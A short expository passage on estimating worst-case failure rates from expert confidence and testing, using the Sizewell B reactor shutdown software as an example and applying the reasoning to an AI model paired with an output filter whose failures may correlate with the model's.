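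To bring the worst case down to 1 in 1,000, the expert has to be 99.91% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. An expert who is only 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 gets a worst case of 5.1%.

That is too pessimistic once testing has begun, because a system that always fails would fail the first test. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. Before any tests, the worst-case probability of failure is 1.05%. After only 50 successes, it is 0.057%, close to the expert's bound. Testing quickly rules out very high failure rates, provided that the oracle can detect the failures.

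The software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency originally had to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. As Bishop and colleagues recount, experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. The assessors then reviewed the whole plant and found that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Regulators licensed the reactor on that basis, and later statistical testing supported the less strict requirement with high confidence.

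An AI developer can likewise make a weaker claim about the AI model and add a second safeguard, such as a filter on its outputs. If the AI model produces harm at a rate of 1 in 500 and the filter blocks 95% of it, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000. But Littlewood and Strigini caution that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the filter blocks only 40% of this AI model's harmful outputs, the combined rate is 1.2 in 1,000, which is above the threshold. The developer therefore has to test the filter on harmful outputs from this AI model. At a rate of 1 in 500, collecting 17 of them takes about 8,500 outputs.
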